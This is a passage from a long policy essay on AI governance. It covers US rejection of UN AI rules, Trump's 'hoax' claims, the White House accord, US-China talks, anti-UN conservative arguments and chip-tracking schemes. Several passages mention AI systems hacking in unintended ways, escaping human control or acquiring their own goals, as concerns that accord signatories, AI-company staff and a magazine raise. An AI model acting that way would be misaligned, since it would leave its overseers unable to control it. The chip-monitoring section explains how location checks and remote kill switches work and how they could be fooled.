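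The phrase separates dangers that officials accept from ones they consider speculative. Helberg's examples included cyber-attacks but not losing control of an AI system. The next day Trump signed his order on early government access to frontier models. The administration therefore already believed that a new model could be dangerous enough for officials to want to see it first.

American officials have also urged the European Union not to regulate AI any further, Nextgov reports. Helberg said in Brussels in April that Europe's rules were driving American companies away and that Europe was falling irreversibly behind. This position seems to conflict with Kratsios's statement that AI governance "must be local", because a European law about AI in Europe is arguably local. The administration could reply that the EU is a supranational body and that its rules fall mostly on American firms, but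 that objection would be as much about trade as about self-government.

### China's influence and America's lead

The complaint about China has some substance. By 2019 Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy. That is a good reason for the United States to send more engineers to the meetings, roughly as the Action Plan recommends. It is a weaker reason to reject the bodies altogether, because Chinese companies would still take part.

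An official might cite November's committee vote for Russia's resolution on AI as proof that nobody should trust UN majorities with AI. A critic might answer that Washington gave up its influence by rejecting the whole project. The vote alone can't settle this, because Washington might have lost even if it hadn't rejected the project.

America's lead in AI gives the administration a separate reason to oppose limits. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that whoever wins at AI "wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to long extracts in *Trump* (2026), a report on the conservative site RedState. If winning matters that much, any limit hurts the leader more than anyone else. But this argument works only for the country in front, because no other country has a reason to protect America's lead. Any state can appeal to sovereignty, including against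 Washington.

### "HOAX"

Kratsios had called the risks speculative, and in September 2026 Trump called them fake. Earlier that month, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had warned that people who build AI models say privately that the models could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry to slow down. On 13 September, in Ireland, Trump described people who wanted a slowdown as a negative force (Stan 2026, *'I am the Hoax Buster'*). The next day he published a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network.

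In one post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and everything else bad was "a HOAX", and likened it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, in The New Republic, a magazine hostile to him, quotes the post at length. A report in PJ Media, a site friendly to him, adds that he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Vice President J.D. Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, according to Stan.

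Trump's question about business leaders is reasonable, but it doesn't help his case much. People usually believe a warning more readily when acting on it would hurt the speaker. If the rules Amodei wants would really bankrupt Anthropic, that is a reason to think he means what he says. If they would instead help Anthropic by burdening smaller rivals, he has a motive to exaggerate, but then Trump is wrong about the bankruptcy. Philip Morris faced a similar charge when it supported the 2009 law that put cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration, and competitors complained that the law would protect Marlboro's position.

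David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a host of the podcast *All-In*, has a theory that fits this precedent better. PJ Media reports that he blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. They presumably meant that the leading laboratories wanted to frighten governments into restricting cheaper rivals. This theory, in which the laboratories gain from regulation, contradicts Trump's, in which regulation would ruin them.

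Some of what Sacks describes is real. A few large donors, many of them close to effective altruism, have funded a good deal of AI safety work, and Anthropic has hired people from Biden's White House. On the other side, Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Nobody can tell from either side's funding how dangerous AI is. The New Republic also argues from financial interests, pointing to shares it says Trump bought in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects.

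Trump supports his accusation mostly with a comparison to climate change. He told the General Assembly that the "very same people" who had said everyone would be dead in 12 years from global warming were now saying that AI would kill us all. The figure seems to come from a 2018 report in which the UN's climate panel wrote that emissions would have to fall by almost half by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. The panel did not predict that everyone would die. Scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the climate, as The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) notes, so the comparison may not help him. The people warning about AI are also mostly not the ones who warned about the climate. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, for example, made their names writing about AI and other risks from technology.

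The PJ Media writer prefers Trump's light regulation to what Bernie Sanders would do, but thinks calling the warnings about AI a manufactured hoax is "not helpful" because the stakes are too high for political games. So someone can support the administration on who should regulate AI and still disagree with Trump about whether it is dangerous.

### Whether any official said "world government"

In the same UN speech, Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build "a globalist scheme" of control over AI. This is the closest that he or his officials have come to accusing safety advocates of wanting a world government. The phrase implies that someone is plotting to take power away from nations, but Trump did not say who, or that their aim was a world government. He also rejected global government in the speech, but Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence'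 and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that remark separately from the passage on AI, next to a promise to oppose global taxes.

Kratsios accused officials of using safety as an excuse for centralisation, and Sacks accused AI companies and Democrats of manufacturing panic, but neither accused them of planning a world state. Thiel did, but he holds no office. When Trump says "globalist", people who already believe the accusation will hear it whether or not he means it, so he can appeal to them without having to defend it.

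Elsewhere in the speech he sounded less certain that there was nothing to worry about. He announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He said that the government would be "very careful" and would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. A libertarian might find that promise more worrying than anything Guterres has proposed, because the department, unlike the UN's panel, can prosecute people. It poses no problem for a sovereigntist, who wants American officials to hold the power and may not mind how much they have.

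### The White House accord

On 29 September, a week after the speech and about two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promised four layers of checks: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside evaluator, and a board committee to oversee everything.

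The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method.

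The four-point AI accord that Trump and industry leaders signed does not affect American sovereignty, since no government registers or inspects anything under it. But it does bear on whether the danger is a hoax. The signatories agreed to monitor the "alignment" of their models, a term taken from safety researchers, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), in the conservative Western Journal, quotes a concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump could rightly say that a badly behaved model is a long way from the end of humanity, but both worries concern AI systems doing things that nobody asked them to do.

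The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Although Kratsios had warned in New Delhi that a focus on safety entrenches incumbents, six of the largest AI companies will write these standards together.

The warnings continued after the signatures. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

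### Talking to Beijing

Four days before the accord, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents had also agreed on the new name. But Beijing's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

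Reuters reported the plan for the talks on 21 July. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for them because it feared losing the race. Officials from the two countries had already met under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, to discuss AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

On 10 November 2026 in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's own account of the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he presented it as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" while the countries keep competing. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command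 of this technology". He also warned against illusions about how much the two governments have in common.

Trump travelled to Shenzhen the following week for the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, where he said on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). At the same meeting, Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety and for human control of AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, so the public has only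 Bessent's account of the agreement, and neither government has a written commitment to hold the other to.

These talks fit the claim about authority fairly well. Kratsios had told his New Delhi audience that he hoped AI would be an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy", and Helberg had allowed for coordination on particular harms. In a deal between two governments, each consents to every term and can withdraw, and no third party gives orders. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also mentions a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, which the United States signed on 15 November with nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan. The same reasoning applies to that declaration.

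The talks fit the word "hoax" much less well, since governments don't set up an emergency channel for an invented danger. Trump's defenders can reply that he was mocking the idea of robots taking over the world, while the channel might cover hacking or a misread military system. Bessent's phrase about keeping human judgement in command weakens that distinction, though, and Guterres could have used it himself. Human control over weapons was the first thing Guterres asked the Security Council for in September 2025, at the meeting where Kratsios rejected centralised control. Guterres wanted the promise in a binding treaty open to everyone, while Trump and Xi apparently made a looser version of it to each other in private. The two sides seem to disagree here mostly about where the promise should be made and how binding it should be.

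Other countries have less reason to be pleased, because if two governments settle how the world handles its most powerful AI systems, they mainly protect their own sovereignty. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "single set of global principles and standards". Britain also signed the November declaration, so its government evidently sees no contradiction between the two approaches.

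Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. So far their officials have agreed only to talk, swap testing methods and report accidents, none of which requires either country to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. The principle of sovereignty would not rule out inspections either. Few American conservatives consider Ronald Reagan a globalist, yet he signed the INF Treaty, which let Soviet inspectors watch the gates of a missile plant in Utah for thirteen years. A president who wanted to refuse similar inspections for AI could argue that Chinese inspectors would learn too much about how America stays ahead. That argument is about winning the race, and it would be just as strong if nobody had proposed a UN agency.

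## The anti-UN right's case, from the John Birch Society to AI

Robert Welch, a retired candy manufacturer who believed that the Republican president Dwight Eisenhower was an agent of the communist conspiracy, founded the John Birch Society in Indianapolis in December 1958. Since 1959 the society has campaigned for the United States to leave the United Nations, under the slogan "Get US out!". After vandals destroyed one of the society's banners, Terrell (2026) wrote in *Vandalized Banner Revives Interest in The John Birch Society* that the damage had started people talking about withdrawal again.

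Terrell's article appeared in the society's magazine, The New American, which calls the UN a "world-government trap". The magazine was already warning about the UN and AI in 2017. Christian prophecy sites and conspiracy-minded newsletters now publish similar warnings, and all of them draw on an argument much older than AI.

### "Get US out!"

The society took its name from an American missionary and intelligence officer whom Chinese communists had killed. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the society appeared soon after communist governments had spread through Asia and Eastern Europe. Welch thought a small group of conspirators was steering the United States into a Soviet-style world government. Much of the country dismissed his followers as a lunatic fringe. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, about his book *Birchers* (2023), the historian Matthew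 Dallek argues that they changed the Republican Party anyway, because a few thousand tireless activists could outmatch millions of voters.

Campaigners against the UN have told much the same story ever since. Someone exaggerates or stages a crisis, and an unelected elite then offers a treaty or plan that looks harmless. At first it requires only inspections or a register, but in the end Americans lose the protection of their Constitution.

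In September 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush told Congress that a "new world order" could emerge from the crisis. In his bestseller *The New World Order* (1991), the television preacher Pat Robertson wondered whether the phrase meant something different to members of a secret society. In the following years, armed militias watched for UN troops and black helicopters. The John Birch Society supported the militia movement, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and militia members repeated its demand to keep the country out of the UN and the UN out of the country.

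In 1992, 178 governments adopted Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development. It was non-binding and consisted largely of advice on subjects such as farming, housing and transport. Its American opponents thought environmentalists had exaggerated the crisis it was meant to address, and they saw zoning rules and cycle lanes as first steps towards abolishing private property. Tom DeWeese's American Policy Center was one of the most persistent opponents. In 2012 the Republican National Committee condemned Agenda 21, and Alabama passed a law against it.

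Registration mattered most in the fight over the Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2013 to regulate international sales of weapons, from warships to rifles. Its preamble recognises each country's right to regulate guns on its own territory, but the treaty encourages governments to keep records of imported weapons and, where appropriate, their end users. The National Rifle Association warned that this would lead to a register of American gun owners. The Obama administration signed the treaty, the Senate never voted on it, and in 2019 Trump told the association's convention that he was withdrawing the signature.

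Neither forecast came true. A 1986 law still forbids a federal gun register, and landowners in the many states that passed no law against Agenda 21 still own their land. Gun campaigners can reply that the treaty did no harm because they stopped it. The warning that Americans would lose the Constitution was always the weakest part of the story, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no treaty can free the government from the Constitution's limits. But a treaty can expand Congress's powers. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the court let Congress regulate the hunting of migratory birds under a treaty, though lower courts had treated that as a matter for the states.

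### AI joins the story

Alex Newman, a foreign correspondent for The New American, told this story about AI earlier than most. Newman (2017), in *UN Wants Artificial Intelligence to Advance Agenda 2030*, warned of a future in which supercomputers programmed by "totalitarian technocrats" make nearly every important decision for people. He has since reissued the article in his newsletter, saying it first appeared "over a decade ago". But the original is dated 27 July 2017, and he discussed it four days later on a Christian radio programme, VCY America's *UN Promotes Artificial Intelligence to Advance Its Goals* (2017). Yudkowsky and OpenAI did not publish their proposals for tracking computing power until 2023, so Newman cannot have been answering them.

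Newman was responding to the "AI for Good" summit, which the UN's International Telecommunication Union held in Geneva in June 2017. Some 500 delegates discussed how AI might reduce poverty, hunger and disease. A UN office was also advertising for an adviser to analyse telephone data, satellite images and social media. Newman saw this as central planning by computer. He argued that the UN mostly wants to use AI, not restrict it, but that officials already cite its dangers as a "pretext" for giving the UN more power. He also objected that the agency's head, Houlin Zhao, was a Chinese communist. Within two years, Chinese companies were proposing facial recognition standards at the agency.

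Others have since written their own versions of this argument. The New American returned to the subject in Dragu (2025), *AI: The Globalists' Tool for World Government*. Prophecy News Watch, a site that interprets current events through the Bible, published one article in May 2026 and another in September. The blog Prophecy Update reproduced the first in *Proposed Global AI Body* (2026), and SeekAndFind (2026) reposted the second on the conservative forum Free Republic in *The UN Wants The Keys To AI*. Mike Adams, who runs the alternative-health and conspiracy site Natural News, made his case in *The Civilizational War Over AI*, which he published as healthranger in about May 2026. In November a pro-Trump newsletter, tierneyrealnewsnetwork, divided the whole AI industry into patriots and globalists.

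| Who wrote it | The enemy | How the enemy gains control | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman, July 2017 | The UN, Beijing and big technology companies | Mass data collection, planning by computer, and fear of AI as an excuse for global rules | Leave the UN |
| Dragu, October 2025 | "Globalists" in governments, the media and international bodies | Surveillance on the Chinese model, helped along by fear of AI | Civic pressure, above all for privacy |
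| Prophecy News Watch, May and September 2026 | The UN and other unelected international bodies | Global standards that shape what AI tells people | Close scrutiny; no particular law |
| Adams, about May 2026 | "Globalist technocrats" and the political left | AI that runs only in central data centres, with censorship built in | Open-source AI on people's own machines |
| tierneyrealnewsnetwork, November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Apple | Closed models whose owners can refuse a government's orders | Open-weight models |

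Only Newman repeats the John Birch Society's 1959 demand that the United States leave the UN. He urged readers to support the American Sovereignty Restoration Act, which would end American membership. The Texas congressman Ron Paul had introduced a version in 2007 that would also have cut off American funding and removed UN employees' diplomatic immunity. Congress has never passed it. Around the time of Newman's article, Politico listed defunding the UN among the society's goals, according to DeSmog's summary of the report. The second Trump administration has since withdrawn the United States from 31 UN-affiliated organisations, but not from the UN itself.

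If the United States left the UN to protect itself from AI rules, it would give up its veto in the Security Council. Supporters of withdrawal could answer that a country outside the UN has no duty to obey the Council, but American companies would still have to do business with countries that have that duty.

Prophecy News Watch asks for less because its writers expect a worldwide ruler who decides who may "buy or sell", as the Book of Revelation describes, and they don't think Congress can prevent it. Dragu relies heavily on John Lennox, an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford who writes on Christianity and AI. Lennox also expects a world government, but he still wants Christians with scientific training to work on AI and bring their ethics into it.

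### Fear as the pretext

Dragu begins with his family's life in communist Romania, where he was born and where the secret police recruited informers among neighbours and relatives. The authorities jailed his father twice for trying to defect, and the family got out less than a year before the regime fell in December 1989. Dragu suggests that the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu might have died in old age if he had had China's surveillance technology.

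Dragu does not think AI itself will take over. He treats artificial general intelligence as something "that might never be created", and thinks worrying about it distracts people from cameras, facial recognition and data collection. So he looks for a motive when governments or companies warn about superintelligence, and finds one in Thiel's argument that frightened people will accept a world state. He also reports that Thiel told Lennox in person that he feared AI would bring about a totalitarian government. In the same passage he criticises Thiel's company, Palantir, which he says is building a centralised database on Americans for the government.

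The quotation from Thiel also shows that this argument differs greatly from the one about chips. Thiel told the *New York Times* that people would demand global "compute" governance, and The New American prints the word as "compute[r]". Dragu then predicts that the UN will propose international control over "our keyboards", which suggests inspectors in homes rather than data centres. He doesn't mention a chip register or a limit on training runs, though Yudkowsky had called for both in 2023.

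Most of Dragu's evidence concerns governments rather than the UN, and some of it is sound. A January 2022 US government report found that intelligence agencies were buying personal information about Americans from commercial sellers. Dragu also objects to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants and can then search them for information about Americans. A proposal to require a warrant for those searches failed in the House of Representatives in April 2024 on a 212 to 212 vote. This evidence supports Dragu's demand for privacy better than it supports his title, because the UN played no part in any of it.

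The magazine raised the question of pretext again on 9 September 2026 with "The 'Rogue AI' Scare: Threat, Hype, or New Globalist Push?", in which Kyrylenko (2026) asks whether AI systems are really acquiring goals of their own and moving beyond human control. The headline left the question open, but it put the suspicion to the society's readers five days before Trump called the same warnings a hoax. In November the magazine turned to unaccountable government by software in *Rule by Algorithm* (The New American, 2026), a worry that does not depend on any AI going rogue.

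Some writers say openly that AI has replaced an older crisis. Turner, in *Happy Birthday, America. Now Hand Over Your Sovereignty*, writes that global elites are abandoning climate change as their justification and that "AI is the new vehicle", while the system of control stays the same. She lists Trump's Board of Peace in the same coalition. Her theory explains why people who spent years fighting Agenda 21 can now campaign about AI with few changes. It is also nearly impossible to test, because both climate warnings and their disappearance count as evidence of the plan.

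The UN did not create the fear of AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about dangerous AI years before Guterres appointed an advisory body on it in 2023, and in September 2026 the loudest warnings came from current and former employees of AI companies. The UN could still use that fear as a pretext, which is all Newman claimed in 2017.

### Censorship more than chips

These writers most fear an AI that tells people what to believe. *Proposed Global AI Body* asks whether a global authority would classify biblical views on gender, marriage or human life as "dangerous misinformation". It also imagines pro-Israel opinions disappearing from view and algorithms restricting Christian ministries. The September article from Prophecy News Watch adds other questions people might ask an AI instead of a search engine, such as whether an election was fair or who has the historical claim to Jerusalem.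 Because the user gets a single answer, whoever influences it has more power than a newspaper editor.

Adams shares the fear but expects people to escape it. He writes that the left cannot survive if anyone can download a model and question it about vaccines or climate data, and he predicts laws against "AI contraband", meaning programs that people run on their own computers to produce forbidden answers. After the November 2026 midterms, Newman's newsletter, libertysentinel, advertised an episode of his programme about UN attempts to control AI and online speech, as if they were one project. Tom DeWeese has also moved from Agenda 21 to AI. In *We Must Stop the Growing AI Threat To Our Freedom*, he is mainly afraid of digital identity systems that could track people's money, healthcare and friendships.

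The proposals to limit computing power would hardly affect religious speech. OpenAI's 2023 post explicitly left it to each country to decide what an AI may say. MIRI's draft treaty limits the size of training runs and does not cover what the resulting models may tell users about marriage or Jerusalem.

The safety proposals do match the fear in two places. Plan A's ban on new advanced open-weight models would create something like Adams's contraband, though not because the models' answers are politically unwelcome. MIRI's draft would stop scientists from publishing some research on how to train AI. That is censorship in the ordinary sense, and a free-speech campaigner has good reason to object. Yet Adams, Dragu and Prophecy News Watch don't mention this restriction, perhaps because few of their readers do machine learning research.

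Adams also accuses the technocrats of building huge data centres to hoard computing power while ordinary people go without. Rules that applied only to large clusters would restrict the companies he accuses and leave his own computer alone, though he would probably not trust the government to stop there.

### The companies as globalists

The villains of the Agenda 21 years were mostly officials and environmentalists, but the AI versions often include companies. Newman already listed Google, Facebook and Microsoft among the participants in the UN's 2017 summit. *Proposed Global AI Body* was a response to OpenAI. According to the article, Chris Lehane, the company's vice-president of global affairs, had suggested an American-led body that would include China and be modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Prophecy News Watch presented this as a step towards "one-world governance",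 in which unelected bodies gain authority over nations.

That article has a point. A body that sets rules for the whole industry would affect OpenAI's smaller competitors, and OpenAI would presumably have more influence over it than they would. But a body led by Washington, with Beijing as a member, would be an odd kind of world government, because its two most powerful members are rivals. A sovereigntist could reasonably prefer it to one run by the General Assembly.

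tierneyrealnewsnetwork takes the accusation furthest. It divides the industry into "Team Trump", which favours sovereign nations and downloadable models, and "Team Globalist", which wants locked models and a single world order. The writer puts xAI, Palantir, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia in the first group, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Apple in the second. The objection to closed models is not silly. A government that rents a model depends on a private company that can change its terms or switch it off. The writer also admits that hostile governments and criminals can download an open model and adapt it.

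The reasons for putting particular companies on the globalist side are stranger. According to the newsletter, Anthropic is there partly because it refused Pentagon terms that would have allowed fully autonomous weapons and large-scale surveillance inside the United States, though Dragu would presumably approve of refusing to spy on Americans. Apple is there partly because it accepted Chinese rules on content for its AI features, but a defender of national sovereignty would normally want companies to obey a country's laws on its territory. "Globalist" here seems to mean a company that might say no to the American government, which is almost the reverse of what Welch meant by it.

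The two teams have also signed the same paper, since Google, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the White House accord.

The UN can share a complaint with its critics. In November, Natural News' *UN approves Russian AI resolution as global power struggle over technology intensifies* (2026) reported the committee vote on Russia's draft. The site filed the article under "Tyranny" and "technocrats", among other subjects. The article's summary says the resolution opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations. Adams, who runs the site, has made the same complaint about corporations for months, but he would want individuals to have the technology, whereas the governments that voted for the resolution want it for themselves.

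### From recommendation to rule

*The UN Wants The Keys To AI*, a September article from Prophecy News Watch, makes a better argument than any about the Antichrist, and it does not need a conspiracy ("No secret meetings are required"). The article says that global governance doesn't require a world government. Discussions produce panels, panels write principles, and the principles become technical standards. Regulators then expect companies to meet the standards, governments copy them into law, and companies change their products to suit hundreds of jurisdictions at once. People end up living under rules that began as recommendations, though no one ever voted to give up sovereignty.

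The process is real, and anti-money-laundering rules are a good example. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes recommendations that are not legally binding. But more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, because the group publicly lists those that fall short, and foreign banks become wary of doing business there. Most voters have never heard of this body, but it is a major reason for Thiel's complaint that nobody can hide their money.

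People inside the UN system also want the UN to have a larger role in AI. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the scientific panel, said in July 2026 that no country can deal with AI alone and that the UN is the body that could deal with it, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The 2024 Global Digital Compact gives the UN "an important role to play in shaping, enabling and supporting" the international governance of AI.

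Critics such as Prophecy News Watch are also right that the UN's Compact covers speech as well as AI. It has a passage on "information integrity", the UN's term for keeping false and misleading material from crowding out reliable information. In that passage, governments promise to cooperate against misinformation and hate speech online, in ways consistent with international law. They also call on developers to counter harms from AI-generated content, including hate speech, and suggest building safeguards into the training of models. Guterres published his own principles for information integrity the same year.

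The phrase "consistent with international law" does not reassure American critics either. The main UN treaty on civil rights requires its members to ban advocacy of racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, but American courts protect much of that speech. When the United States ratified the treaty in 1992, it formally refused to accept that clause. That refusal supports the critics' view that UN free-speech standards are weaker than American ones, but it also shows that a country can join a UN treaty and decline the part it objects to. Nobody has since forced the United States to change its law.

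The article's other evidence is mixed. It cites a count by UN Watch, which campaigns against bias in the UN, of 15 General Assembly resolutions on Israel in 2025 and 11 on all other countries combined. Even someone who thinks Israel deserved criticism might hesitate to let the majority behind those resolutions define "terrorism" for an AI system. The article's Covid example is weaker. An independent panel did call February 2020 a "lost month", but largely because governments waited to act after the World Health Organization had declared an emergency, and the panel recommended giving the organisation more authority.

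#### The reply that the bodies are advisory

Supporters of the UN's work answer that none of its AI bodies can give orders. According to *UN AI Governance*, a guide by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, the Global Dialogue produces only summaries written by its co-chairs and contributions to other UN discussions. The President of the General Assembly has appointed the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, as one of the two co-chairs for the next session, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

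IT-Online reports that the scientific panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and the UN itself. Supporters see this independence as protecting the panel's reports from political pressure. Someone who fears an unelected elite sees forty experts whom voters did not choose and cannot remove. Both descriptions are accurate. AP reported that the General Assembly approved the panel by a large majority over strong American objections. The vote imposed no obligations on the United States.

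In libertysentinel's *UN Chief Joins Launch of Global AI Agency*, Newman's programme describes China's new World AI Cooperation Organization as a body "to control artificial intelligence". The reply that the bodies are advisory fully answers this claim. The organization has no power over countries that don't join, and it is not a UN agency, though Guterres attended the launch ceremony. The same reply only partly answers Prophecy News Watch, whose September article already accepts that the process starts with recommendations, so defenders also have to show why the later steps wouldn't follow.

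Recommendations spread when powerful governments want them to. The money laundering rules worked because the United States and its allies backed them and controlled the banks that everyone needed. On AI, Washington rejects the UN's role outright, and American companies build most of the leading models. A UN standard on hate speech would therefore reach Americans mainly if companies chose to follow it, for example because one model for all markets costs less than several. The First Amendment would not stop them, because it restricts the government, not private firms. This is the part of the argument that deserves concern, but leaving the UN would not prevent it.

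The EU and national governments have already written binding rules on what machines and platforms may tell people, without waiting for the UN. The EU's Digital Services Act lets officials fine very large platforms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they fail to deal with risks such as disinformation. Since 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. His order is much the mildest of the three because it covers only government purchases.

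## Would chip monitoring become surveillance of ordinary people?

Dragu expects international control over "our keyboards", and Thiel imagines a state that monitors every keystroke. The tracking systems engineers have built for AI chips so far are much more limited. They report a chip's identity, roughly where it is and how heavily it is being used, and they do not record what anyone types. Governments could add more intrusive measures later, and home computers may one day be powerful enough to worry regulators.

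### From the factory to the off switch

A complete system, like the one in Plan A, would follow a chip from the factory to the data centre and let somebody stop it there.

| Step | Whom officials would watch | Data they would collect | Does the technique exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration at the factory | Chip designers and manufacturers | Each chip's identity and first buyer | Yes, though no government keeps a full register |
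| Records of resale | Cloud companies and other large buyers, sometimes their customers | Names, owners and intended use | Yes, as paperwork |
| Location check | Data-centre operators | The chip's identity and how long its signal takes to arrive | Yes, accurate to the level of a country |
| Data-centre inspection | Data-centre operators | Number of chips, serial numbers, security arrangements | Yes, but inspectors are scarce |
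| Proof of what code ran | AI developers | Fingerprints of the training run, and in some designs the code and data | Only as research designs |
| Remote halt | Whoever runs the chip | Whether the chip has a valid permit | Crude versions are possible, but not yet a secure one that rival governments could share |

Registration is the easiest step because few companies make the chips. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) already ship with a built-in digital security certificate, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese report. An official would only have to record who bought each one.

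To check where a chip is, a server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Singapore is more than 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that answers a Singapore server that quickly isn't in China.

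Dorsey's commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), points out that a smuggler can slow a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so cheating only makes the chip look as if it might be farther away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared several methods and also found timing the most promising. Timing isn't foolproof, though. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues for tracking but admits that software-only checks are easier to fool than checks designed into the hardware, though a smuggler equipping a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

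Dorsey says a timing check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which runs on customers' servers, collects more. According to CafeF, it reports power use, temperature, hardware status and system configuration as well as network delay. None of this reveals what a user asked a chatbot, but power readings do show when a chip is busy. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors use those readings to help check what a data centre is doing.

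Electronic checks appeal to governments partly because inspectors are scarce. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has so few resources that stopping smugglers has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Proving what code ran is much harder. In Yonadav Shavit's design, which Mowshowitz relied on, chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and an inspector would repeat a few stretches of it to check whether the fingerprints matched. The inspector would have to see some of the developer's code and data, so the secrets at risk would mostly belong to companies.

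To let an authority halt chips remotely, engineers could make them stop unless they hold a current permit that it has signed electronically. If Washington and Beijing both had to sign, either could stop the chips by refusing. Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten that this is Plan A's eventual goal, but he concedes in a footnote that the technology might not be ready and that governments might have to use cruder kill switches until it is. One of his readers pointed out that a signed reply proves an official is talking to the right chip, but not that the chip has actually stopped.

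Most people will never own an AI chip, but many use one every day through a chatbot. A government that only counts and locates chips learns nothing about these users. If it can also halt a data centre, it can cut off everyone who depends on the AI running there, but it still doesn't know who they are. The government could surveil ordinary people if it could read the data going in and out. Plan A's devices on data-centre cables could read this data, and Alexander does not discuss them in defending the chip rules.

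### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander published his essay in July 2026 to answer people who had called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. The rules would require chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them to register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell their chips.

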